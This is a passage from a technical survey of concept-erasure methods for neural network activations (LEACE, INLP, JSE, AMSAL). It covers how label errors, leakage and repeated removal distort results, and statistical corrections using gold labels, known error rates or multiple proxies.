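The predictor can also be nonlinear. EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, derived a version that uses f(x) = E[z | x], the best possible prediction of z from the activation:

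x′ = x − s·(f(x) − E[z])/Var(f(x))

Of all the edits that depend only on the activation and remove its covariance with z, this one changes the activations least. With unlimited data, unrelated label errors don't change this edit either, because they turn the best prediction into α + c·f(x), and regressing the activations on that gives the same result. But f is hard to estimate when activations have thousands of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network on a large data set, but an imperfect estimate of f no longer guarantees zero covariance.

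### Correct labels can still leak

If every example has a gold label, R² is 1 and subtraction achieves linear erasure. EleutherAI calls this Oracle LEACE. For a two-valued concept, the edit is

x′ = x + (P(z=1) − z)·δ

where δ is the difference of means for z. When half of the examples have z, the method subtracts δ/2 from those that have it and adds δ/2 to those that don't. No other way of removing the covariance changes the activations less. The average squared change under ordinary LEACE is larger by a factor of one over the share of z's variance that a linear probe can explain. With noise of variance 1 in the running example, that factor is about 3.5. The disadvantage of the oracle version is that every new example needs its own label.

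He and colleagues point out that, as with ordinary LEACE, a linear score can still rank examples by z afterwards. In the running example without noise, the score's AUROC is 0.81.

EleutherAI also warns about a problem specific to the label-dependent version. Because the edit depends on z, it can add information about z that the activation didn't contain before. Suppose one entry is always 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.51 when z is present and 0.49 when it is absent. The original entry contains almost no information about z. Subtracting the group means leaves −0.51 or 0.49 when z is present, and −0.49 or 0.51 when it is absent. Both groups now have a mean of zero, but each of the four values occurs in only one group, so the edited entry identifies z exactly.

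In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends ordinary LEACE for training new networks. Ordinary LEACE is a fixed map whose output depends only on the activation, so it can't add information about z. The label-dependent version is probably safer with a trained network, since its later layers can't learn the new pattern.

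Researchers outside AI encounter the same problem. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Confound-leakage* by treating the target itself as the confound, so subtracting it should have made prediction harder. Instead, on data about which bank customers would open a deposit account, a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the subtraction. The features had hardly changed, and the median correlation between the old and new versions was 0.99.

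Subtraction might have improved the predictions by removing noise that hid a real signal. To test this, Hamdan and colleagues first shuffled every feature, which destroyed any connection with the target. Subtraction then raised the tree's AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99, so the information must have come from the subtraction itself. Across ten data sets, subtraction improved decision trees' predictions on eight and a simple neural network's on seven. Logistic regression did worse, as it should. Confounds less closely related to the target also seemed to leak on five data sets.

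Subtraction can leak the target when features have limited precision, as in the example with four values, or when their distributions are skewed or otherwise irregular. A few extreme values can pull a group's mean to one side, and subtracting that mean then shifts all the ordinary values in the group. In a simulation in the preprint by Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), random features with a skewed distribution leaked the target but normally distributed ones did not. In another simulation, rounding a random feature to one decimal place before the subtraction let a decision tree explain about 70% of the variance of an unrelated target.

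The preprint also describes a medical case in which Hamdan and colleagues tried to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings of 126 people. Removing age, sex, education and depression scores from the 6,016 speech features raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score raised it to 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they shuffled the features first. A doctor using this model might diagnose ADHD in people who were only depressed.

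*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) attributes a smaller improvement to leakage. Removing sex, age and education slightly improved its predictions of cognitive test scores from speech. An improvement alone is weaker evidence of leakage than the shuffling test, because removing noise could also cause it. But the shuffling test missed the leakage in one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, because the leakage depended on how the feature and the confound varied together.

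Activations rarely take only two values, but networks often store them at low precision, and some entries may have skewed distributions. A nonlinear probe trained after per-example subtraction could therefore detect a pattern that the subtraction created. If the researcher subtracted proxy labels, the pattern would reveal the proxy, not z itself. In the running example, a probe that recovered the proxy perfectly would predict z correctly 80% of the time.

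### Accurate measurements of only part of a confound

An accurate measurement can still miss most of a confound. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *DeGMatch* when choosing examples to train a language model for particular tasks, such as AIME, an American mathematics competition. A candidate scored highly if its gradient, which describes how training on it would change the model's parameters, resembled the gradients of 50 reference problems from the competition. But the scores correlated at 0.72 with the length of the candidate's solution, which suggested that they reflected more than relevance to the competition.

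Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the references with other examples of similar length that the model predicted about equally well. The old and new rankings of the candidates had a correlation of 0.86, whereas the ranking should have changed a lot if the scores depended mainly on relevance to the competition.

They then regressed out length, predictability and gradient size, using a linear and a more flexible regression on the scores and a third regression on the gradients themselves. These reduced the correlation between score and length to between −0.11 and −0.17, but the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79. Subtracting the average gradient and projecting out the 50 directions with the most variance reduced the correlation between the rankings to 0.28, even though the scores still had a correlation of 0.34 with length. A low correlation with the measured variable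 therefore did not reliably show that the confounding was gone.

The experiment used gradients rather than activations, and the substitute references may have had some legitimate similarity to the competition problems. The projection also relied on confounding to account for much of the variance. The 50 directions contained about 87% of the variance among the candidates' gradients. If the target concept also varies strongly, removing the highest-variance directions without using labels could remove the target too.

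## Removing directions repeatedly and how errors build up

For a two-valued concept, SAL and LEACE remove a single direction. An older approach removes one direction after another until no linear classifier can predict the concept. Errors add up with each removal, and also when a researcher removes several concepts or edits several layers.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

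1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from the activations.
2. Project its weight vector w out of every activation, using the map I − w·wᵀ/(wᵀw). The classifier now gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, project out its weights, and continue until no new classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the combined map is an orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

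Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings. They computed proxy labels from the embeddings themselves, labeling words as male or female by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting these labels fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35, although a small neural network still reached 85.0% after 35 rounds. Removing ten directions chosen by hand left linear accuracy at 80.7%.

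Most of those 35 rounds were probably unnecessary. In Shao and colleagues' test on similar word lists, SAL needed two directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the space less. Most of INLP's effects appeared only after linear classifiers had fallen to chance accuracy. These later effects may include a large rise in how well the embeddings matched human judgements of word similarity, from 0.373 to 0.489 on one test, in which case the rise would have little to do with removing gender.

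### Why one round leaves information and later rounds remove the target

If a classifier has weights b, projecting them out leaves a covariance with z of

s − b·(b·s)/(b·b)

This is zero only if b is parallel to s. In the earlier two-dimensional example, b was not parallel to s, so one round of INLP left information about z. A second round removes the only remaining direction and leaves nothing of the activations, whereas SAL and LEACE removed just one dimension.

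Removing the direction that best predicts a concept does not generally hide the concept, though it does for some objectives. For example, s is the direction with the largest covariance with z, and removing it leaves no covariance. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification. INLP needs many rounds even on its own training data, so overfitting isn't the main reason.

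In the running example without noise, the first classifier for z has weights v_z, and projecting out that direction leaves exactly y·v_y. This is the ideal result, but INLP continues because y still predicts z with 90% accuracy. The second classifier has weights v_y, so the second round removes the target completely.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they removed the author's race from a tweet sentiment classifier. When race and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When the race and sentiment labels agreed on 80% of tweets, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some loss was to be expected, because the original classifier had probably used race as a clue to sentiment, but 67% is well below the 75% that remained after removal when the two were unrelated. Accuracy fell this far even though they trained each round's race classifier on tweets of a single sentiment,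 which should have made sentiment less useful for predicting race. They may have run too many rounds, since they found that the number of rounds controls the trade-off between accuracy and bias.

Later rounds also fit noise. With n labels and d dimensions, a least-squares classifier appears to explain about d/n of the labels' variance in its training data even if no signal remains. With 10,000 labels and 4,000 dimensions, that is 40%. Label errors unrelated to other features of the input shrink the remaining signal by c but leave this noise unchanged, so the classifier starts fitting mostly noise in an earlier round. Errors related to other features form a pattern that also appears in new data. For example, if a keyword rule misses z in short texts, a later round can remove information about text length.

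### When removal makes a clean classifier use the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that even the first round can do damage. They assume conditions that favour the classifier for z: the activations are fixed, the target and the confounding concept have separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates are enough to predict z perfectly. Training finds the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches this solution on perfectly separable data if trained long enough.

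A further assumption describes the correlation between the two concepts. The best classifier that uses only the concept's coordinates has a few examples nearest its boundary, and it must also be possible to classify these examples correctly using the target's coordinates.

In that case, the classifier can increase its margin by using the target. Suppose the target's coordinates get a small weight ε, and the other weights shrink to keep the weight vector's length at 1. The shrinking reduces the margin by an amount proportional to ε², but the target's coordinates add an amount proportional to ε. For a small enough ε, the margin grows, and examples farther from the boundary stay outside it. The trained classifier therefore uses the target even though this doesn't make it more accurate.

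If a classifier uses both the concept's coordinates and the target's, projecting out its weights mixes the two sets, and later rounds can't separate them. If the classifier ignores the concept's coordinates, the first round damages only the target. Each further round shortens the activations as long as it finds a new direction in which they vary, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

The assumption about the nearest examples fails in the noise-free running example, where all four possible activations are equally close to the boundary and y predicts z incorrectly for two of them, so the first classifier there was clean. With noise of variance 1, a least-squares classifier for z has weights proportional to v_z + 0.73·v_y. After one round of INLP removes this direction, the score of a target classifier that used only v_y becomes 0.65·y − 0.48·z plus noise, which now depends on z.

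Kumar and colleagues tested for this effect. They trained target classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the confounding concept, so the concept couldn't help predict the target label. They then froze the classifiers and applied INLP to the classifiers' input. They fitted INLP on datasets in which the correlation between the concept and target labels ranged from none to strong. If INLP removed only the concept, the classifiers' accuracy shouldn't have changed.

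| Target | Concept to remove | Target accuracy after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence contains a number word (synthetic) | Sentence length | 50% at every level of correlation |
| One sentence contradicts another | Negation words | Chance, unless the labels were uncorrelated |
| Tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60%, unless the labels were uncorrelated |
| Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race | Below 60%, unless the labels were uncorrelated |

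In the synthetic data, accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. Stopping as soon as it falls isn't a solution, because the classifier may already rely more on sentence length. Kumar and colleagues changed the length of the synthetic sentences and measured the effect on the classifier's predicted probability. When the labels agreed on 80% of examples, target accuracy dropped at about the seventh round. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

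These results also undermine *amnesic probing*, in which researchers conclude that a model uses a concept if removing it lowers the model's performance. Performance fell here even though the classifiers hadn't used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while preventing another classifier from predicting the concept. They proved that a representation that still contains the concept can have a larger margin for the target than a clean one, even when that classifier is equally accurate on both. Training can therefore lead to the representation that still contains the concept. In their experiments, adversarial removal reduced but didn't eliminate reliance on negation words. It didn't clearly help on the other three data sets, and it caused one clean classifier to start using the concept.

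These results concern older methods, although Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. Erasing a concept in one step, as LEACE does, avoids the repeated losses. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the concept detectable, whereas LEACE removed 17.

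One-step erasure also mixes z into a clean score for y, which becomes a multiple of y − 0.8·z in the running example. A clean classifier therefore starts using the concept whenever y and z are correlated in the data used to fit the erasure. Projecting out the within-group covariance avoids this because it removes only v_z.

### Estimating both concepts together

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, JSE, that aims to prevent the loss of the target by estimating its directions too. JSE trains two logistic regressions at once, one for z and one for y, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It projects out the direction for y and repeats the fit until it finds no more directions for the target. The direction for z found at this point can no longer rely on the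 target. JSE then restores the target's directions, removes the one for z and starts again.

A direction must pass two statistical tests to count as belonging to a concept. It must predict that concept better than a constant guess would, and better than it predicts the other concept. INLP uses only the first test.

Holstege and colleagues compared the methods by removing a confounding concept, training a new linear classifier for the target and testing it on data where the target and the confounding concept were unrelated. In Waterbirds, the target was bird type and the confounding concept was background. The pairs were hair colour and sex in CelebA, and contradiction and the presence of two exclamation marks in MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of y and z, when the two concepts agreed on 90% of the training data.

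| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

When the concepts were unrelated in training, all the methods had nearly the same accuracy. At 90% agreement, LEACE's results on Waterbirds follow the pattern predicted by the score y − 0.8·z. This score separates the two bird types by only 0.2 when each appears against its usual background, but by 1.8 when the backgrounds are swapped. After LEACE, accuracy was 61% and 79% for birds against their usual backgrounds, compared with 91% and 95% for birds against swapped backgrounds. Without removal, birds were easier to classify against their usual backgrounds.

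LEACE achieved zero covariance with z in this comparison, as designed, but that was the wrong goal for these tests. JSE instead leaves z predictable to the extent that the target predicts it. JSE also assumes that the two concepts occupy perpendicular directions. When Holstege and colleagues set the angle to 75 degrees in simulated data, JSE did slightly worse but still beat the other methods. They suspect that the concepts overlap in BERT's activations, which would explain why LEACE did better on MultiNLI.

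These experiments used correct labels. Because JSE gives equal weight to the losses for y and z, errors in only one set of labels can tilt both directions. In the running example, a least-squares version of JSE finds v_z exactly when the labels are correct. Flipping 20% of the labels for z turns this estimate of v_z by about 2 degrees when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and by about 22 degrees when the standard deviation is 1. The same errors don't change the direction that SAL or LEACE finds with unlimited data.

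### Removing several concepts

Suppose a researcher wants to remove two concepts with unit directions u₁ and u₂ from a learned direction w. Subtracting the first gives

w′ = w − (w·u₁)·u₁

which has no component along u₁. Subtracting the second gives w″ = w′ − (w′·u₂)·u₂, and now

w″·u₁ = −(w′·u₂)·(u₁·u₂)

If u₁ and u₂ have a cosine of 0.5 and w′·u₂ is 0.4, the second subtraction brings back a component of −0.2 along u₁. Reversing the order leaves a component along u₂ instead. Repeating both subtractions multiplies the error by (u₁·u₂)² each time, so the error shrinks slowly when the directions are similar. The differences of means for y and z in the running example have a cosine of 0.98, so each repetition would remove only about 5% of the error for two concepts like these.

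Joint removal avoids the problem. With both directions as the columns of a matrix U, the map

I − U·(UᵀU)⁻¹·Uᵀ

removes everything in the plane they span, and the order doesn't matter.

When a researcher edits activations instead, the second concept is the one that partly remains. Suppose both projections were fitted on the original activations, and u₁ and u₂ are parallel to the two concept covariances. If their cosine is 0.5, applying the first projection and then the second leaves 43% of the length of the second concept's covariance. Fitting the second projection on activations already edited by the first removes both covariances. LEACE can also remove both in one step, using a column of labels for each concept. Belrose and colleagues show that these labels can be numerical scores as well as categories.

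Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* how common such overlaps are. When they trained directions separately on photographs of celebrities, concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar directions. They then retrained all the directions at once, penalizing any that weren't perpendicular. Within 300 passes through the data, the directions were almost perpendicular and separated their concepts nearly as well as before. But a very strong penalty would probably produce perpendicular directions that no longer match any concept. Even a moderate penalty produces the wrong directions if the network itself represents two concepts along overlapping directions.

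An error in the first estimate also affects later ones. In the earlier calculation, with 1,000 labels and 20% of them flipped, the estimated direction was 28 degrees from the true one, so removing it left 46% of the concept's vector in place. Suppose the difference of means for a second concept originally contained 0.8 times the first concept's vector. After the first removal, it still contains a remainder about 0.37 times as long as that vector. The researcher then projects out a mixture of the second concept, what is left of the first, and the sampling error in the first estimate. If the first proxy's errors were related, the remainder can have the opposite sign. Estimating both covariances from the original activations and removing them jointly keeps the first error out of the second estimate, although both errors still affect the final map.

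### Erasure at every layer

Order also matters in concept scrubbing. Belrose and colleagues use this term for fitting and applying LEACE at each layer in turn, which they did to erase part-of-speech information from language models.

The cost was high in other models besides the LLaMA 7B described earlier. The table gives their prediction loss in bits per byte of text:

| Model | No removal | LEACE | Token frequency only |
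|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The two largest Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Removing the same number of random directions at every layer raised the loss by at most 0.02 bits in these models. Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that language models rely on parts of speech. However, the labels were proxies produced by an automatic tagger, whose mistakes probably depended on the text.

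Some of the loss may also come from damage that accumulates across layers. In the running example, one erasure leaves y − 0.8·z, from which a threshold recovers y. If the next layer computes that threshold and passes on only the result, its output again predicts z with 90% accuracy. A second erasure then removes y completely. This happens even when the labels for z are correct.

### What accumulates and when to stop

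Repeated removal can leave concept signal behind, destroy target signal and fit noise. These respond differently to more rounds and more labels:

| What accumulates | Main cause | With more rounds | With more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed concept signal | The removed directions differ from s | Shrinks | Usually shrinks |
| Lost target signal | The target predicts z, or the label errors depend on the target | Grows | Doesn't shrink |
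| Fitted noise | Too few labels for the number of dimensions | Grows | Shrinks |

Holstege and colleagues found that INLP did worse on their simulated data as the training set grew. If the problem were fitted noise, more data would have improved INLP's performance. They suggest that a larger sample makes it easier for INLP to detect that the target predicts z, so INLP removes the target more often.

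Removing directions fitted to noise does little damage in each round, but the damage adds up. Removing one random direction from a d-dimensional space reduces the squared length of the target's vector by 1/d on average. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 360 random directions would reduce it by about 47% on average.

A stopping rule needs to check both concepts on examples held out from fitting the directions. These examples should have gold labels for z and come equally from the four combinations of y and z. Before removing a new direction, the researcher computes each held-out example's score along it. The researcher should remove the direction only if this score predicts z clearly better than chance and better than it predicts y. Otherwise, the researcher keeps the direction and stops.

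In the noise-free running example, this rule accepts v_z, which predicts z perfectly and y at chance. It rejects v_y, which stops INLP before the round that destroys the target. With 400 held-out examples, a useless score has an accuracy between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so a direction should exceed 55% to count as predictive. Finding 100 examples of each of the two rare combinations by random sampling takes about 2,000 gold labels. Because the held-out examples influence when to stop, the final evaluation needs new ones.

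Proxy labels can't simply replace the gold labels in this rule. In the original data, v_z predicts the proxy with 80% accuracy and the target with 90%, so the rule would reject v_z even though it is the correct direction. Balancing the held-out examples by target and proxy label doesn't help, because v_z then predicts the proxy with 64% accuracy and the target with 83%. If the proxy's errors are random flips, comparing the accuracies in the original data gives the right answer for v_z only if the proxy matches z more often than y matches z.

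## Correcting for errors in the labels

Unrelated label errors don't change the direction that a projection removes, so a researcher who believes the errors are unrelated can project without correcting for them. Related errors do need a correction. Matching and per-example subtraction also need one, because even random flips distort their results. The corrections differ mainly in how much extra information they need, ranging from gold labels for a few hundred examples to nothing.

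### A small set of gold labels

Suppose N examples have proxy labels, and an expert provides gold labels for n of them, chosen at random. The concept covariance can then be estimated as

ŝ = Cov(x, p) over all N examples + average of (x − mean)·(z − p) over the n gold examples

The second term estimates Cov(x, z − p), and adding Cov(x, p) gives Cov(x, z) = s. This works whatever causes the proxy's errors. If the proxy errs more often when the target is present, it also does so in a random gold sample, so the average includes the effect.

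Only mislabelled examples contribute to the second term, because z − p is zero for the others. The rater who confused the two concepts mislabelled 50 examples in 1,000. Averaged over all 1,000, the contributions of these 50 come to −0.025·v_y + 0.025·v_z. Adding this to the rater's covariance, 0.225·v_y + 0.225·v_z, gives the correct 0.20·v_y + 0.25·v_z.

The idea comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which used it for means and regression coefficients. Its correction for logistic regression averages the product of the inputs and the prediction errors, as the formula above does. In tests on real data, the method needed fewer gold labels than an analysis without predictions to reach a statistically significant result. It needed 316 instead of 799 in a study of protein structure, but the reduction was smaller in a study of gene expression, from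 900 to 764.

The saving depends on how often the proxy is wrong. In a direction where the activations contain only noise of variance σ², the estimate has a variance of about

σ²·e/n + σ²/(4N)

where e is the share of wrong proxy labels. Gold labels alone give σ²/(4n). If N is very large, a proxy that is wrong 5% of the time reduces the number of gold labels needed to a fifth, but one that is wrong 20% of the time reduces it only to four-fifths. Above 25%, the correction is noisier than ignoring the proxy.

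*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by choosing a weight λ between the two approaches, which here means replacing p with λ·p in both terms. The weight that minimizes the noise is the slope from a regression of z on p, which is 0.6 for the random flips in the running example. With this weight, the number of gold labels needed falls to 1 − R² of the number needed without a proxy, or 64% in the example. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for how many gold labels a study needs, given the number of predictions available.

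In thousands of dimensions, the correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Without correction, the confused rater's covariance is 6 degrees from s, so an orthogonal projection leaves 11% of the covariance with z. With 4,000 dimensions and noise of standard deviation 0.1, a correction based on 200 gold labels typically gives an estimate 17 degrees from s, which leaves 30% of the covariance. Reducing the angle to 6 degrees takes about 1,600 gold labels.

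A researcher who suspects that the errors depend only on y and z can avoid most of this noise by keeping only the part of the correction in the plane spanned by Cov(x, p) and Cov(x, y). The researcher can estimate both vectors from all the examples. In the running example, the true correction lies in this plane, so 200 gold labels reduce the error from 6 degrees to about 2, given enough proxy labels. This restricted correction would miss errors related to a third feature, such as text length.

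The gold sample doesn't have to give every example the same chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with

z̃ = g + (R/π)·(z − g)

Here g is a prediction of z from the proxy and any other known features, R is 1 if the expert labels the example and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that R is 1. R/π therefore averages 1, so z̃ averages z however bad the prediction is, and the covariance of x with z̃ is an unbiased estimate of s.

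This lets the expert focus on suspicious examples. With the random flips, 180 of the 200 errors per 1,000 examples are among the 260 where the proxy and the target disagree, but with the confused rater, none are. Labelling more of the disagreements would therefore save effort with the random flips and waste it with the confused rater. It wouldn't bias either estimate as long as every example had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

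In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, treating 90% accurate labels as correct gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the truth only 40% of the time. They also used a language model's labels to estimate how common certain kinds of text were in real datasets. For misinformation, the model was right 78% of the time, but using its labels directly gave a bias of 9 percentage points. Adding 100 gold labels removed the bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the gold labels alone. For toxicity, the model was right only 57% of the time, and its labels added almost nothing to the gold labels, reducing the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.9.

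The correction fails if the gold labels are wrong or come from a different population. It can also fail if a researcher trains the proxy on the gold examples, because the proxy will then make fewer errors on them than on other examples. Egami and colleagues avoid this by dividing the gold examples into groups and predicting each group with a model trained on the others. Zrnic and Candès (2023) address the same problem in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* and report that their method consistently has more statistical power than setting aside some gold labels for training.

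A gold set corrects averages but not individual labels. Researchers can therefore use it to correct a projection or a difference of means, but not to decide which way to move an unlabelled activation in per-example subtraction.

### Known error rates

Sometimes a researcher knows how often a proxy errs, perhaps from a published test, but has no gold labels for the data at hand. Let α be the chance that the proxy reports z when it is absent, and β the chance that it misses z when it is present. Among examples with the same y, let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers with proxy labels 1 and 0, and t₁ and t₀ the true numbers with and without z. On average,

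n₁ = (1 − β)·t₁ + α·t₀ and n₀ = β·t₁ + (1 − α)·t₀

Solving these equations gives

t₁ = [(1 − α)·n₁ − α·n₀]/(1 − α − β)

t₀ = [(1 − β)·n₀ − β·n₁]/(1 − α − β)

In the running example, 370 of the examples with the target have a proxy label of 1 and 130 have a 0. Both error rates are 0.2, so

t₁ = (0.8·370 − 0.2·130)/0.6 = 450

t₀ = (0.8·130 − 0.2·370)/0.6 = 50

These are the true counts. The same equations correct the sum of the activations in each cell, provided that the errors don't depend on anything else in the activation. Dividing the corrected sums by the corrected counts gives the true cell means, and the reweighted difference of means is exactly v_y. Matching on the uncorrected proxy left 83% of the gap in z.

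*Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2018) applies this matrix correction to labels from text classifiers. It defines the error rates as the chance that z is absent given a label of 1 and present given a label of 0, but the formula is correct only if the rates are the chance of a wrong label given the true value of z. Here, among examples with the target, the rates given the label are 0.03 and 0.69, and using them would give t₁ = 85 instead of 450.

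The error rates must also be specific to each target group. The confused rater mislabels 5% of all examples with z and 5% of all examples without it. Applying those overall rates to the examples with the target gives t₁ = 500 and t₀ = 0, which would mean that all of these examples have z. The correct rates for this group, α = 0.5 and β = 0, give t₁ = 450 and t₀ = 50.

Small mistakes in the assumed flip rates can have large effects, because the formula divides by 1 − α − β. If a researcher assumes 25% random flips instead of 20%, the estimate of t₀ falls from 50 to 10. Sampling errors also grow, and Celis and colleagues measure that growth by the largest sum of absolute values in a row of the inverse matrix, which is 1.67 with 20% flips and 10 with 45%.

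Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data and Yelp reviews, and their results varied enormously. On the simulated data, ignoring the errors worked better than correcting for them, probably because the classifier was almost perfect. They suggest that the correction may be more useful for finding how much bias a proxy could introduce than for recovering the exact answer.

### Two or three independent proxies

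A second proxy can correct per-example subtraction without gold labels or known error rates. Suppose that p₁ and p₂ both have unrelated errors, and that the errors are also independent of each other. The researcher subtracts γ·p₁ from each activation, where

γ = Cov(x, p₂)/Cov(p₁, p₂)

If c₁ and c₂ are the two shrinkage factors, the numerator is c₂·s and the denominator is c₁·c₂·Var(z), so γ = s/(c₁·Var(z)). The covariance with the true concept is then

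Cov(x − γ·p₁, z) = s − γ·c₁·Var(z) = 0

Economists use the same ratio in a method called *instrumental variables*. It works because p₂ is uncorrelated with the errors in p₁, so the two labels vary together only through z.

With two labels that each flip at random 20% of the time, γ is 1.33·v_y + 1.67·v_z, about 2.8 times the coefficient from an ordinary regression on one label. The difference of means for y becomes 0.36·v_y, which is the same direction that correct labels give. Subtracting a single proxy gave a direction of v_y + 0.67·v_z, which still contains v_z.

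However, the method doesn't clean individual activations. The larger coefficient moves each mislabelled activation further in the wrong direction, and the variance along v_z rises from 0.25 to 0.44. The edited activations also correlate with p₁'s errors, which a probe could learn to detect. The method is therefore better suited to cleaning a learned direction than to editing activations for later use.

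If the proxies share errors with covariance κ, the denominator is too large and the subtraction too small. The share of the covariance with z that remains is

κ/(c₁·c₂·Var(z) + κ)

In the running example, a correlation of 0.25 between the two labels' errors leaves 31% of the covariance. If both labels make exactly the same errors, 64% remains, as with a single label. Labels from two prompts given to the same language model probably share many errors, and so do labels from two models that rely on the same surface features.

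Related errors in p₂ change γ in the same way that they rotate a projection. Related errors in p₁ don't affect the covariance with z if they are independent of p₂'s errors, but they can contaminate the direction learned for y. A researcher with one label of each kind should use the more trustworthy one as p₂.

The method is also unstable when the labels are poor. With two labels that are each wrong 40% of the time, Cov(p₁, p₂) is only 0.01, and with 1,000 examples the sampling error in this covariance is almost as large. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (Kottler and Cochran, 2026) describes similar instability in earlier two-proxy methods. It proposes using factor analysis to summarise what many proxies have in common and then adjusting for that summary.

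With three independent proxies, a researcher can also estimate how accurate each one is. Their covariances give

R₁² = Cov(p₁, p₂)·Cov(p₁, p₃)/[Cov(p₂, p₃)·Var(p₁)]

In the running example, three labels with 20% random flips have pairwise covariances of 0.09, so the formula gives 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, the correct value.

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) count how often each combination of labels from three proxies occurs, then use those counts to solve for the proxies' error rates and the true frequency of the concept. A matrix correction can then use the error rates. They call weak proxies preferable because accurate guesses about someone's race or sex would threaten that person's privacy.

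Their result requires proxies that are better than chance, have the same error rates, and are independent of one another given the true attribute. Under these conditions, three proxies are necessary and sufficient. Raters who are all drawn towards the target violate the independence condition. Three copies of the confused rater, each guessing separately when the concepts disagree, would appear to have an R² of 0.90 when the true value is 0.81.

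Zhu and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Three classifiers predicted each person's race from their name, with an average accuracy of 69%. When these race labels were used without correction, the measured gap between racial groups in predicted reoffending was off by 41–51%. The correction reduced the error to 11–31%. Some error probably remained because classifiers that all use names make similar mistakes.

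On a data set of faces, they simulated proxies that met the independence condition. With proxies that were only 58% accurate, the correction reduced the error in the same kind of gap from 78% to 9%. But with proxies that were 82% accurate, the same version of the correction increased it from 7% to 21%. The correction can therefore work with weak proxies, but it doesn't always help. The tests measured and reduced unfairness in classifiers' outputs, but didn't involve removing concepts from activations.

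### Labels not attached to examples

A researcher may know how many examples have z without knowing which ones. AMSAL, the algorithm from *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, can work from such totals. It starts with a random assignment of labels to examples and then alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the covariance between the activations and the assigned labels, and find the directions in which they vary together most.
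2. Reassign the labels to fit those directions as closely as possible, while keeping the number of examples with each label close to the known total.

For a two-valued concept, the second step gives the label 1 to the examples furthest along the current direction. The algorithm runs for up to 100 rounds from each of three random starts, keeps the assignment with the best fit, and removes that assignment's directions with SAL.

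The method works well when z is the most obvious division in the data. On GloVe embeddings of words associated with men and women, it recovered every gender label. On professional biographies represented by BERT, it got 85% of the gender labels right, and erasure had the same effects on accuracy and bias as with the true labels. When FastText represented the biographies, it got only about 55% right, and erasure reduced the typical gender gap from 0.20 to 0.17, compared with 0.12 using the true labels.

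The method fails when the concept to keep is easier to find than the concept to remove. In a test on tweets, the aim was to remove the author's ethnicity and keep the sentiment, with both evenly balanced in the data. The assigned labels matched ethnicity on 55–59% of tweets but sentiment on 74–76%. Removing the directions found with these labels reduced sentiment accuracy from 77% to 52%, close to guessing, whereas SAL with the true ethnicity labels left it at 76%. Using correct labels for 20% of the examples to choose among the assignments raised sentiment accuracy only to 57%, probably because none of the assignments was good.

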